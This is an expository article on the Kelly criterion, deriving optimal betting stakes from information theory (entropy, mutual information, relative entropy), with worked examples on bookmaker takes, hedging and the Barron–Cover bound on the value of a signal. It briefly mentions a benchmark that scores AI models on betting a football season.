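# The Kelly criterion: how information becomes an advantage in betting and other repeated decisions

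## The betting game and how information is measured

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much to stake on a repeated, favourable bet so that wealth grows fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet that the bettor calls correctly 60% of the time, the stake is a fifth of current wealth. John L. Kelly Jr., a physicist at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, worked out the rule. His paper *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) linked this maximum growth rate to information theory, the mathematical study of communication that his colleague Claude Shannon had founded eight years earlier. A gambler who uses private signals to bet at fair odds can grow wealth no faster than the signals deliver information, as Shannon defined it. Edward Thorp later applied the rule to blackjack and then to securities, and Bill Benter applied it to horse racing in Hong Kong, as Grady, Parker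 and colleagues (2026) recount in *KellyBench*.

### The repeated bet

Suppose two evenly matched baseball teams play each other every week, and a bookmaker offers even money on either team. Even money means that a winning one-dollar bet returns two dollars, including the original dollar, and a losing bet returns nothing. A bettor has a tipster who names a winner before each game and is right 60% of the time. The winner of the game is the outcome, X, and the tip is the signal, Y. A signal, also called side information, is anything the bettor observes before betting that correlates with the outcome.

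The bettor reinvests all winnings, so each stake comes out of the wealth left by earlier bets. The stake can be any share of that wealth, down to fractions of a cent. The rounds are independent, so last week's result doesn't affect this week's, and the tipster's mistakes fall at random. Kelly regarded reinvestment and freedom to vary the stake as the essential requirements of the theory. To show what happens without reinvestment, he imagined a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not the winnings. This gambler's profits add up rather than compound, so he does best to bet the whole dollar each week on the outcome with the highest expected return, which is not the best strategy for a bettor who reinvests.

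### Reading odds as probabilities

Bookmakers quote odds in several formats. The easiest to calculate with is the gross payout, o, which is the amount returned per unit staked on the winning outcome, including the stake. Europeans call gross payouts decimal odds, and even money is o = 2. American bookmakers quote long odds as the profit on a $100 stake. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) gives the example of the bookmaker FanDuel offering +390 in January 2023 on the Boston Celtics to win the basketball championship, which is a gross payout of 4.9.

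A bet breaks even on average when the chance of winning is 1/o, one divided by the gross payout. That is 50% at even money and about 20% for the Celtics. A bettor whose true chance of winning, p, is higher than 1/o has an edge, which is the expected profit per unit staked, p × o − 1. The tipster's client has an edge of 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2, or 20 cents per dollar staked.

The bookmaker takes no cut if the values of 1/o for all the possible outcomes add up to exactly one, because a bettor could then spread money over the outcomes in proportion to 1/o and get all of it back whatever happened. The total is usually more than one. *Forecasting football matches by predicting match statistics* (2020) has an example with odds of 3 and 1.4 on the two possible results, so 1/o is 0.333 and 0.714, and the total is 1.048. Someone who splits $100 in the same proportion, betting $31.82 and $68.18, gets back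 $95.45 either way. The missing 4.5% is the take, the share of stakes that the bookmaker keeps. Dividing 0.333 and 0.714 by their total gives the implied probabilities, r, which are 0.318 and 0.682 and add up to one.

Racetracks set odds differently. All the money bet on a race goes into a pool, the track takes a percentage, and the holders of winning tickets share the rest. ARCI's *Calculation Of Payouts And Distribution Of Pools*, the model rule of the American racing commissioners, sets out this procedure. NYRA's *Wagering Info & FAQ* lists the percentages for the New York tracks, which take 16% from bets on a single horse and 24% from bets on the first three in order. If the public has put $400 of a $1,000 win pool on one horse, the track keeps $160 and a winning dollar brings back $840/$400, or $2.10. The inverse of 2.10 is 0.476, which rescales to 0.40, the horse's share of the pool.

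Takes of this size greatly reduce the edge of a bettor with a modest signal. American sportsbooks kept roughly 10.2% of stakes in 2025, up from 6.9% in 2019, according to Legal Sports Report's *Sportsbooks Make More Money From Slower Betting Growth In 2025*. Grady and colleagues found a margin of about 5.3% in the English Premier League odds they used. On an even contest, a take of 10.2% cuts the gross payout from 2 to about 1.80, which lowers the edge from a tipster who is right 60% of the time from 20% to under 8%. At the New York win take of 16%, the payout is 1.68 and the edge is below 1%.

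Rescaling also treats every outcome as equally overpriced, but bets on unlikely outcomes tend to lose more on average than bets on likely ones, a pattern known as the favourite-longshot bias. Goto, Takeishi and Yairi (2026), in *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis*, measured it on 90,014 football matches and five bookmakers by raising each 1/o to a power before rescaling. A power of one would mean no bias, and the best fit was between 1.06 and 1.15 for every bookmaker. With a power of 1.15, the outsider's estimated probability in the match with odds of 3 and 1.4 drops from 31.8% to 29.4%.

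Odds are fair when the probabilities they imply equal the true ones and there is no take. At fair odds, a bettor without a signal can expect no growth. Kelly thought that pool betting drifts towards fair odds, apart from the track's take, because bettors put money on any outcome that pays too well until its payout falls to a fair level.

### Why repeated bets call for logarithms

Suppose the bettor stakes a quarter of current wealth on every tip, a share picked only for its round numbers. A win multiplies wealth by 1.25 and a loss multiplies it by 0.75. After W wins and L losses, starting wealth V₀ has become

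V_N = V₀ × 1.25^W × 0.75^L, where N = W + L.

The order of wins and losses doesn't affect the final amount. One win and one loss leave 1.25 × 0.75 = 0.9375 of the starting money, so a bettor who wins exactly half the games loses money.

Products are awkward to average, and the logarithm turns them into sums. In base two, log₂ 1.25 is 0.322 and log₂ 0.75 is −0.415, so

log₂(V_N / V₀) = 0.322 W − 0.415 L.

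Each bet now adds its own term, and the terms are independent draws from one distribution. That is the situation the law of large numbers covers: the average of many such draws settles at the expected value, here 0.6 × 0.322 − 0.4 × 0.415 = 0.027. The long-run average is the growth rate,

G = lim (1/N) log₂(V_N / V₀) as N → ∞,

in bits per bet. One bit per bet means that wealth doubles every time. A rate of 0.027 means about 1.9% growth per bet, and a doubling every 37 bets or so.

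Averaging wealth itself gives a much larger figure. The expected factor per bet is 1.05, so expected wealth after 100 bets is 1.05^100, or about 131 times the starting amount. A bettor who wins exactly 60 of the 100 has only 6.6 times the starting amount. The 131 is an average over all possible histories, and most of it comes from a small number of very lucky ones. Luck still matters a lot after 100 bets. A bettor with 55 wins has about half the starting money left, and one with 65 wins has 84 times the starting amount.

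Because logarithms add, they also make a convenient running score. KellyBench, by Grady and colleagues, tests AI language models by having them bet through a Premier League season. After each day of matches, the model's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its new bankroll to its old one. The daily scores add up to the logarithm of final wealth over initial wealth, however the model got there.

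Kelly used the logarithm of wealth only because it adds up over repeated bets, so his argument doesn't depend on how much anyone values wealth. Stanford University's *The Kelly Criterion* contrasts this reason with that of Daniel Bernoulli, who used the logarithm in the eighteenth century to measure what money is worth to its owner.

### Entropy, mutual information and relative entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain an outcome is to someone who knows only its probabilities. He asked that it vary smoothly with the probabilities, that it rise with the number of equally likely possibilities, and that breaking one choice into two successive choices leave the total unchanged. Apart from the unit, only one formula does all this:

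H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

This is the entropy of X, in bits. A game between evenly matched teams has an entropy of one bit, and a game whose result is certain has none. Shannon also showed that no code can report the outcomes of X in fewer binary digits, on average, than its entropy. For example, a race between four horses with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 has an entropy of 1.75 bits. A clerk who reports the winners by telegraph as 0, 10, 110 and 111, with the shortest code for the most likely horse, sends an average of 1.75 binary digits per race.

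A signal reduces uncertainty, and mutual information is the average size of the reduction:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the bettor has seen the signal. Before the tip, the baseball game has one bit of entropy. After it, the chances are 0.6 and 0.4, whichever team the tipster named, and the entropy is −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4) = 0.971. The tip carries the difference, 0.029 bits.

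That is surprisingly little for a tipster who picks 60 winners in 100 baseball games, but coin flips would pick about 50. Shannon dealt with the same puzzle for a telegraph line that sends 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. The receiver does not know which digits are wrong, so Shannon subtracted the remaining entropy, 0.081 bits per digit, which leaves 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the 10 wrong digits would leave 990 bits, but the same method would give 500 bits for a line of pure noise, since half its digits would be right by luck.

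| How often the signal is right | Entropy left after the signal (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 55% | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.971 | 0.029 |
| 75% | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.919 |
| 100% | 0.000 | 1.000 |

When a tipster's accuracy is near 50%, the information in the tips grows with the square of the margin over chance, so a tipster who is right 55% of the time provides about a quarter as much information as one who is right 60%. A tipster who is wrong 60% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 60% of the time, and is just as useful if the bettor knows this and bets on the other team.

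Relative entropy compares two sets of probabilities for the same outcome. If p is true and someone acts on r, the average cost in bits is

D(p||r) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / r(x)].

A telegraph clerk who believes that the four horses have equal chances will use two binary digits for each, when an average of 1.75 per race would be enough. The difference, 0.25 bits, is the relative entropy between the true chances and the equal ones. Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets of chances are the same.

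In betting, p is typically the true probabilities and r the probabilities that the odds imply. Once the tip is in, the chances in the baseball game are 0.6 and 0.4 while the odds still imply 0.5 and 0.5, so D(p||r) = 0.6 log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 log₂ 0.8 = 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits. This matches the mutual information because fair odds imply the chances before the signal, which makes the mutual information the average of the relative entropy D(p||r) over the signals that might arrive. For a tipster who is right 90% of the time, the relative entropy and the mutual information are both 0.531 bits.

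Relative entropy depends on the order of its two arguments. Acting on 50–50 when the truth is 90–10 loses 0.531 bits, while acting on 90–10 when the truth is 50–50 loses 0.737, so false confidence causes the larger loss here. Shannon used "relative entropy" differently in his paper, for the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest it could have.

Relative entropy also measures the error in rescaled odds. Goto and colleagues scored each method of converting odds to probabilities by how much probability it gave, on a logarithmic scale, to the results that occurred. The difference between two methods' scores estimates the difference in their relative entropy from the truth. For the bookmaker with the widest gap, plain rescaling did worse than the best method that needed no past results by less than 0.002 bits per match. That error is small on average compared with a signal worth 0.029 bits,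 though it is larger on longshots.

### The gambler with a private wire

Shannon defined the rate of transmission over a noisy line as the mutual information between its input and output. He justified the definition with a theorem showing that, with suitable coding, a sender can transmit binary digits at that rate with as few errors as desired. Kelly observed that many engineers wanted the rate to be meaningful even where no coding was used, and that some assumed it was. Designers of radar detectors, for example, had maximised the transmission rate, although a radar echo is not a message anyone can encode. Kelly thought this practice was unjustified without further analysis.

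One approach was to assign a cost to each possible error and prefer the system with the lowest average cost, as in John von Neumann's utility theory. Kelly objected that these costs would generally depend on things outside the communication system, so their average could not be identified with Shannon's rate. He also found the approach too general, since it fits nearly any human activity. He argued that a communication system is distinctive because the person at the receiving end can profit from knowing what was sent, or even from a better estimate of it. He therefore looked for a real situation with that feature and a built-in measure of profit, and chose gambling. Lecture slides from Stony Brook University give the paper's original title as "Information Theory and Gambling".

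Kelly's gambler has a private line that brings the results of a chance event before they become common knowledge, while bookmakers still accept bets at the original odds. Some horse racing bettors had a similar advantage. Poundstone (2005), in *Fortune's Formula*, describes the wire services that sent American racing results to bookmakers from the early 1900s, so that customers who had heard the result first could not bet on a horse that had already won. Moses Annenberg, who came to control the largest of these services, learned that a rival was tapping his line. He delayed the results on that stretch of wire and had them telephoned first to his own men, who bet heavily on the winners and caused the rival's bookmakers crippling losses in a day.

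With a perfect line, evenly matched teams and even odds, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles his capital every time. After N bets he has 2^N times what he started with, so G = 1. Kelly remarked that if the games are weekly, the line is worth as much as an investment that pays 100% interest a week, compounded weekly. The line also transmits exactly one bit per game, so in this case its transmission rate equals G.

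The easy argument fails when the wire is noisy. Kelly assumed that each symbol arrives correctly with probability q and wrongly with probability 1 − q. At q = 0.6 the wire is as reliable as the baseball tipster, and its rate of transmission, by Shannon's definition, is 0.029 bits per game. The gambler still gets each report before betting closes, but on average four reports in ten are false, so he has to decide how much of his money to bet on each.

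## Choosing the stake

One way to size a bet is to maximize expected wealth. When the wire is right 60% of the time, each dollar staked at even money adds 20 cents to expected wealth, so a gambler with this aim stakes everything. That is the right choice if the wire is never wrong, but a gambler who keeps doing it with a noisy wire will eventually lose everything.

Kelly calculated that a gambler who stakes everything on each report multiplies his expected wealth by 2q per bet, or by (2q)^N over N bets. At 60% accuracy, ten bets multiply it by 1.2^10, or 6.2. But he loses everything on the first false report. After ten bets, he has a 0.6% chance (0.6^10) of holding 1,024 times his starting money and a 99.4% chance of holding nothing, so his average result is 6.2 times his starting money. More accurate reports only delay the loss. If 99% are true, his chance of still having any money is 37%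 after 100 bets and about one in 23,000 after 1,000.

*The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (Thorp, 2006) also considers the opposite aim, minimizing the chance of going broke. A gambler does that by placing the minimum bet every time, but this minimizes the expected gain too. Maximizing the growth rate leads to a stake in between. It rules out staking everything on a noisy wire, because the first loss reduces wealth to zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

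### The share that grows fastest

Suppose the gambler stakes the same share b of his current wealth on every report. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + b and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b, so the growth rate is

G = q log₂(1 + b) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − b).

To find the best b, Kelly noticed that the two factors always add up to 2, so choosing b means dividing 2 between the case where the gambler wins and the case where he loses. When a fixed total is divided into parts, the weighted sum of their logarithms is largest if each part is proportional to its weight. This is because adding a small amount to a part of size Y raises its logarithm in proportion to 1/Y, and so raises the weighted sum in proportion to the part's weight divided by Y. At the maximum, this ratio must be the same for every part, since otherwise moving a little from a part with a lower ratio to one with a higher ratio would increase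 the sum.

The weights here are q and 1 − q, so the best division is 1 + b = 2q and 1 − b = 2(1 − q), which gives

b = 2q − 1.

At 60% accuracy the gambler stakes 20% of his wealth, and has 1.2 times as much after a win and 0.8 times as much after a loss. Putting these factors back into the growth rate gives

G = q log₂ 2q + (1 − q) log₂ 2(1 − q) = 1 − H(q),

where H(q) is the entropy of an outcome with chances q and 1 − q. For evenly matched teams, 1 − H(q) is also the mutual information between the report and the result. The gambler's money grows at exactly the rate at which the wire transmits information, 0.029 bits per game at 60% accuracy, although nobody has encoded anything.

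The table shows what other stakes do at 60% accuracy, for a bettor who starts with one unit of money.

| Share staked | Growth (bits per bet) | Expected wealth after 100 bets | Wealth after 100 bets with exactly 60 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.022 | 7.2 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.029 | 51 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 0.021 | 339 | 4.4 |
| 40% | −0.004 | 2,200 | 0.78 |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but growth peaks at 20% and is negative by 40%. A win and a loss multiply wealth by (1 + b)(1 − b), or 1 − b², so each such pair loses 1% of wealth at a 10% stake, 4% at a 20% stake and 16% at a 40% stake. A typical run of five bets has three wins and two losses, which makes two pairs and an extra win. At a 20% stake, the extra win adds 20%, the pairs lose about 8%, and the bettor ends about 11% ahead. At a 40% stake, the extra win adds 40%, but the pairs leave only 0.84² ≈ 0.71 of the money, so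 the bettor ends about 1% behind.

The curve is fairly flat near its peak. A bettor who stakes half the best share still gets three quarters of the best growth rate, while one who stakes twice the best share gets no growth. The growth rate reaches zero at a stake of about 38.9%. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* credits the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage with discovering this critical share. A bettor's wealth eventually passes any amount if they stake less than this, and shrinks towards zero if they stake more, even though every bet is favourable.

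Thorp worked through a weaker advantage, an even-money bet with a 53% chance of winning. The best stake is 6% of the bankroll, which doubles the bettor's money about every 385 bets, and the critical stake is just under 12%. Someone who stakes more than that may win quickly at first, but losing streaks will eventually bring the bankroll arbitrarily close to zero. It never reaches exactly zero, because the bettor stakes only a fraction of it each time. Real bets come in units of a cent or a dollar, which makes bankruptcy possible, but Thorp reports that its probability is negligible when the smallest allowed bet is small compared with the bankroll.

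A gambler might prefer a tiny chance of a fortune to maximum growth. Kelly accepted that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued a fortune against being broke. But he claimed that in a game with no end, a gambler who stakes 2q − 1 will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of a gambler who stakes any other fixed share, and stay ahead. Kelly left open whether varying the share from bet to bet could do better, a question Breiman later answered.

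### Proportional betting

A horse race has more than two outcomes, and they are not equally likely. Let p(x) be the chance that horse x wins, and suppose the odds are fair, so the payout o(x) is 1/p(x). After seeing the signal y, the bettor stakes a share b(x|y) of wealth on each horse.

Kelly let the shares add up to one, so the gambler stakes the whole bankroll on every race. The gambler can still keep part of it safe, because with no take, money spread over the horses in proportion to 1/o returns the amount staked whichever horse wins. In the baseball game, a bettor can stake 60% of wealth on the team the tipster names and 40% on the other team. The bettor ends with 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times the starting wealth if the tip is right and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 times if it is wrong. Staking 20% on the named team and keeping 80% in cash gives the same results.

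Staking 40% on one team and 20% on the other would also give 1.2 and 0.8. Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?*, shows that without a take, no single set of stakes is best, and quite different sets can be equally good. Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, points out that for any given outcome, all of these sets leave the bettor with the same final wealth.

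With the whole bankroll spread over the horses, wealth is multiplied by b(x|y) × o(x) when horse x wins. The growth rate is the average of the logarithm of this factor,

G = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [b(x|y) o(x)],

where p(x,y) is the chance that signal y arrives and horse x wins. Fair payouts contribute Σ p(x) log₂ [1/p(x)], which is the entropy of the race, so

G = H(X) + Σ p(x,y) log₂ b(x|y).

The bettor controls only the second term, and it is again a weighted sum of logarithms with a fixed total to divide. The best shares are therefore proportional to the weights, which means

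b(x|y) = p(x|y).

The bettor stakes on each horse a share of wealth equal to its chance of winning given the signal. This rule is proportional betting. With these stakes the second term becomes −H(X|Y), the entropy that remains after the signal, and the growth rate is

G = H(X) − H(X|Y) = I(X;Y).

In the four-horse race, the chances are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the fair payouts are 2, 4, 8 and 8. Suppose the wire is always accurate but reports only whether the favourite won. If the favourite won, the bettor stakes everything on it and doubles the money. If it lost, the other three horses have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Staking in those proportions returns 1/2 × 4 or 1/4 × 8, which doubles the money whichever horse won. The growth rate is therefore one bit per race. This equals the average drop in entropy, from 1.75 bits before the report to 0.75 after it. The entropy after the report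 is zero if the favourite won and 1.5 bits if it lost, and each happens half the time.

After a report that the favourite lost, a bettor could instead put everything on the horse that pays 4. This would still double the bettor's money on average, but half the time the bettor would lose everything.

### Why the odds drop out

Kelly then dropped the assumption of fair odds but kept the assumption of no take. The growth rate with proportional betting becomes

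G = Σ p(x) log₂ o(x) − H(X|Y).

The payouts affect how fast the money grows, but only through a term that doesn't involve the stakes. The best stakes are therefore still the probabilities given the signal, and the gambler can ignore the posted odds when placing bets. Breiman proved the same result for any set of outcomes that don't overlap.

When a bettor divides all their money among the horses, a higher payout is not a reason to bet more on a horse. Raising the stake on a horse by 1% increases the bettor's wealth by 1% in the races it wins, whether it pays 2 or 200, so the gain on a logarithmic scale is the same. The extra money comes from the stakes on other horses, and the logarithmic loss in the races they win doesn't depend on their payouts either.

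Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, give an example in which three outcomes have chances of 10%, 30% and 60%, and pay 100, 10 and 1.5 times the stake. Staking in inverse proportion to the payouts would earn a certain profit of 29%, a growth rate of 0.36 bits per race. A bettor who maximises growth instead stakes 10%, 30% and 60% of their money. They lose 10% in 60% of races, but their money grows at 0.72 bits per race. Raising the first payout from 100 to 1,000 increases this growth rate to 1.05 bits but doesn't change the stakes.

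The best stakes are independent of the payouts only when the bettor spreads the whole bankroll across the outcomes. Suppose two evenly matched teams, the Reds and the Blues, are playing, and a bookmaker who underrates the Reds pays 2.5 on them and 1.67 on the Blues. The implied probabilities are 0.4 and 0.6, so there is no take. When the 60% tipster names the Reds, proportional betting puts 60% of the bankroll on the Reds and 40% on the Blues, which leaves 1.5 times the starting wealth if the Reds win and 0.67 times if they lose. A bettor who backs only the Reds gets the same results by staking one third of the bankroll and keeping the rest in cash. This bettor's stake depends on the payout, and at even money it would be one fifth.

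Mistaken odds also help a bettor who has no signal. In the example, someone who knows that the teams are evenly matched stakes half on each, and ends with 1.25 times the money if the Reds win and 0.83 times if the Blues do. The growth rate is 0.029 bits per game, which by coincidence is almost exactly the rate that the tipster's signal gives at fair odds. In general the growth rate is D(p||r), the relative entropy between the true probabilities and those that the odds imply. Relative entropy is positive whenever the two differ, so any departure from fair odds helps the bettor, whichever outcome the bookmaker overrates. Kelly thought this gave further meaning to the term "fair odds".

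A signal adds its mutual information on top:

G = D(p||r) + I(X;Y).

If a bettor has the tips and also knows that the odds are wrong, their money grows at 0.058 bits per game. All of this growth comes from games in which the tipster names the Reds, which yield 0.117 bits each. When the tipster names the Blues, the Reds' chance falls to 0.4 and the Blues' rises to 0.6. The odds already imply these chances, so the bettor's stakes return the original money whichever team wins.

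All this assumes that the bettor knows the true probabilities. Tune (2013), in *Gambling with Side Information*, writes the growth rate for any set of shares b as D(p||r) − D(p||b). The first term measures the bookmaker's error and the second measures the bettor's. If the second is larger, the bettor loses money, however wrong the odds are.

### When the bookmaker takes a cut

A take makes it expensive to bet on both teams instead of holding back cash. Suppose the bookmaker pays 1.9 on either of two evenly matched teams, which is a take of 5%. A bettor who spreads the whole bankroll 60–40 ends each game with 1.14 or 0.76 times the money, and the growth rate is −0.045 bits. The take applies to the entire bankroll, so it lowers the growth rate by 0.074 bits per game, while the tip adds only 0.029.

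The bettor has to hold some money back and stake a share b on the team that the tipster names. With p for that team's chance of winning, a win multiplies wealth by 1 + b(o − 1) and a loss multiplies it by 1 − b. The growth rate is highest where a slightly larger stake gains as much from the wins as it costs in the losses:

p(o − 1) / [1 + b(o − 1)] = (1 − p) / (1 − b),

which gives

b = (op − 1) / (o − 1).

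The top of the fraction is the edge, and the bottom is the profit per dollar on a winning bet, so bettors call the formula "edge over odds". At even money it reduces to 2p − 1. If the edge is zero or negative, it is best not to bet.

For the same edge, longer odds call for a smaller stake. Stanford University's notes compare a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, at even money, with a loaded die that shows a six 20% of the time and returns 6 times the stake. Both bets have an edge of 20 cents on the dollar, but the bettor should stake 20% of wealth on the coin and only 4% on the die. The die's growth rate is 0.0055 bits, less than a fifth of the coin's.

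At a payout of 1.9, the tipster who is right 60% of the time gives the bettor an edge of 14%. The best stake is 0.14/0.9, or 15.6% of the bettor's money. The growth rate is then 0.016 bits per game, so the money doubles about every 63 games, instead of every 34 at a payout of 2. The table shows the same comparison for other levels of accuracy.

| How often the tip is right | Best stake at even money | Growth (bits) | Best stake at a payout of 1.9 | Growth (bits) |
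|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4% | 0.001 | none | 0 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | 5.0% | 0.002 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | 15.6% | 0.016 |
| 75% | 50% | 0.189 | 47.2% | 0.153 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | 78.9% | 0.472 |

The take removes a larger share of the growth when the signal is weaker. The loss is 11% for a tipster who is right 90% of the time, 45% at 60% accuracy and more than three quarters at 55%. A tip that is right 52% of the time still carries information in Shannon's sense, but nobody can make money from it at these odds, because the break-even accuracy is 1/1.9, or about 52.6%.

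At the New York tracks' payout of 1.68 on an even contest, a bettor must be right 59.5% of the time to break even. The 60% tipster's best stake is then only 1.2% of wealth, and the money takes about 14,700 bets to double.

### Ranking the outcomes

In a race with a take, the bettor also has to decide which horses to back. Kelly's 1956 paper gives the full procedure for this, although many later writers, including Whelan, use the name "Kelly criterion" only for the two-outcome formula. A bettor who receives a signal before each race repeats the procedure every time, using the probabilities given that signal.

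The bettor first ranks the horses by p × o, the expected return per dollar staked. Then the bettor goes down the list and, after adding each horse, calculates

F = (1 − sum of p) / (1 − sum of 1/o),

where the sums cover the horses added so far. With no horses on the list, F is 1. The share to hold back is the smallest positive value that F reaches. The stake on each horse is p − F/o, or nothing if that is negative.

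Suppose three horses have chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and pay 2.5, 3 and 3.5 times the stake. The reciprocals of these payouts add up to 1.019, so the take is just under 2%.

| Horse | Chance | Payout | Expected return per dollar | F after adding the horse | Stake | Final wealth if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.833 | 20% | 1.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.750 | 5% | 0.90 |
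| C | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.70 | not positive | none | 0.75 |

The bettor holds back 75% of the bankroll and stakes 20% on horse A and 5% on horse B, and the bankroll grows at 0.032 bits per race. In Long's version, which is easier to do by hand, the bettor keeps adding horses as long as the next one's expected return per dollar is higher than F, the fraction held back given the horses chosen so far. Horse B is added because 0.90 is more than 0.833, and horse C is left out because 0.70 is less than 0.75.

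Long also explains why the procedure works. Cash keeps its value whichever horse wins, so holding it amounts to having a stake on every horse. The bettor's 75% in cash is equivalent to staking 30% on A, 25% on B and 21.4% on C, because each of those stakes would return 75% of the bankroll if its horse won. Adding the actual stakes brings the total to 50% on A and 30% on B, equal to their chances of winning. This is proportional betting again, with cash covering most of the stakes. The cash already counts as a 21.4% stake on C, more than the horse's 20% chance of winning, so the bettor adds nothing. Placing the equivalent bets with the bookmaker would cost 76.4% of the bankroll instead of 75% because of the take.

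Oddly, this solution includes a bet on horse B, which loses ten cents on the dollar on average. Kelly remarked that a classical gambler would never make such a bet. It raises the growth rate because it is a hedge. If the bettor backed only A, the two-outcome formula would give a stake of 16.7%, leaving 1.25 times the starting money if A won and 0.83 times if it lost. A dollar is worth more after a loss than after a win because it adds a larger percentage to what is left. The marginal value of a dollar bet on B is its expected return divided by the bettor's wealth if B wins, 0.90/0.833 = 1.08, while a dollar kept in cash is worth exactly 1. Betting more on B therefore raises the growth rate until the bettor's wealth when B wins reaches 0.90 times the starting money. With the hedge, the growth rate is 0.032 bits, compared with 0.029 for A alone.

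The hedge even raises the expected profit, because it allows a larger bet on A. The stake on A rises from 16.7% to 20% of wealth, which adds 0.8% of wealth to the expected profit, and the 5% stake on B subtracts 0.5%. Expected profit rises from 4.2% to 4.5% of wealth. Buraimo, Peel and Simmons, in *On The Positive Expected Utility of Combination Wagers*, prove that expected profit always rises when it is best to back two outcomes and one of them has a negative expected return. The profit per dollar staked always falls, in this case from 25% to 18%, because the bettor stakes more in total.

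The hedge can be larger than the bet it protects. In one of Buraimo and colleagues' examples, a bet on an outsider that pays 11 has an edge of 25%, and a bet on the favourite, which pays 1.5, loses 1% on average. The bettor stakes 2.9% of wealth on the outsider and 3.75% on the favourite. In a contest with only two outcomes and a take, however, the bettor never backs both sides, because holding cash gives the same protection at a lower cost.

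Ferguson and Gilstein compare the stakes that maximise growth with those chosen by bettors with other attitudes to risk. In their example, four horses have chances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 of winning and pay 7, 4, 2 and 6 times the stake. The bettor who maximises growth holds back 82% and stakes 8% on the first horse and 9% on the second. The second horse gets slightly more money because it wins more often, although its average return per dollar is lower. A more cautious bettor, who minimises the expected value of one divided by final wealth, holds back 91%. One who is almost indifferent to risk holds back only 2.5% and puts 71% on the first horse. None of the three bets on the last two horses.

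Whelan (2025), in *On optimal betting strategies with multiple mutually exclusive outcomes*, found that risk-averse bettors in general, not only those who maximise growth, should sometimes hedge by backing outcomes with negative expected returns. How often they should do so depends on how far they disagree with the bookmaker. In his 2023 paper, Whelan simulated events with five possible outcomes and a margin of 4%, and let the bettor's probabilities differ from the bookmaker's by a random amount, typically between one and three percentage points. For bettors who maximise growth, between 12% and 21% of bets had negative expected returns, and total stakes were 1.3 to 2.2 times what the two-outcome formula would give if applied to each outcome separately. In a study of 1,910 British horse races by Sung and Johnson, which Whelan describes, the bettor would have placed only 565 bets on 492 races,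 and hardly any of them were hedges. Whelan attributes the difference to their method of estimating probabilities, which gave estimates close to those implied by the bookmakers' odds.

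## Finding the most a signal can be worth

At even money, the 60% tipster raises a bettor's growth rate by 0.029 bits per game, the full mutual information of the tips. At a payout of 1.9, the gain is only 0.016. In *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, Barron and Cover (1988) proved that in any market where people reinvest, whether in bets, shares or both, a signal raises the growth rate by at most its mutual information with the payoffs. The tips therefore can't add more than 0.029 bits per game at any odds or with any choice of bets, and each bit of information can at most double a bettor's wealth compared with what it would have been without the signal.

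The theorem treats every bet as an asset. Let Xᵢ be the factor by which money in asset i multiplies during a round. Cash has a factor of 1, a share that rises by a tenth has 1.1, and a bet has either its gross payout or zero. At the start of each round the investor divides all their wealth among the assets, without borrowing, so that wealth multiplies by some factor S, the average of the Xᵢ weighted by the shares held. The growth rate is the average of log₂ S. If Δ is the best growth rate with the signal minus the best without it, the theorem states that

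0 ≤ Δ ≤ I(X;Y).

Δ is never negative because the investor can always ignore the signal.

### What a mistaken belief can cost

Barron and Cover derive the upper limit on a signal's value from a more general result about mistaken beliefs. Suppose the true probabilities of the payoffs are p, but an investor believes they are m and chooses the mix of assets that would grow fastest if m were true. The growth rate of this mix falls short of the best mix for p by at most D(p||m), the relative entropy between p and m.

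The proof starts by showing that, under m, the average of S/S_m is at most 1, where S_m is the wealth factor of the mix that is best under m and S is that of any other mix. Moving a tiny share of wealth from the best mix into the other one changes the average logarithm of the wealth factor in proportion to the average of S/S_m − 1. If this average were positive under m, the move would raise the growth rate, so the original mix would not have been the best.

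Now let S_p be the wealth factor of the mix that is best under the true probabilities. The loss from the mistake is the true average of log₂(S_p/S_m). Multiplying and dividing by p/m inside the logarithm splits it in two:

loss = Σ p log₂ [(S_p/S_m) × (m/p)] + Σ p log₂ (p/m).

The last sum is D(p||m), so it remains to show that the other sum is not positive. The logarithm curves downwards, which means that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The first sum is therefore at most

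log₂ Σ p × (S_p/S_m) × (m/p) = log₂ Σ m × (S_p/S_m).

On the right, p cancels, leaving the average of S_p/S_m under the mistaken probabilities. That average is at most 1, by the property of the best mix, so its logarithm is at most zero. If the investor rules out something that can happen, D(p||m) is infinite and the result holds trivially.

A signal can raise the growth rate by at most the mutual information between the signal and the outcome. Someone who ignores a signal y acts on the original probabilities p(x) when the true ones are p(x|y). By the result on mistakes, this lowers the growth rate by at most the relative entropy between p(x|y) and p(x). Averaged over all possible signals, that relative entropy is the mutual information. The gain from using a signal equals the loss from ignoring it, so the gain has the same limit.

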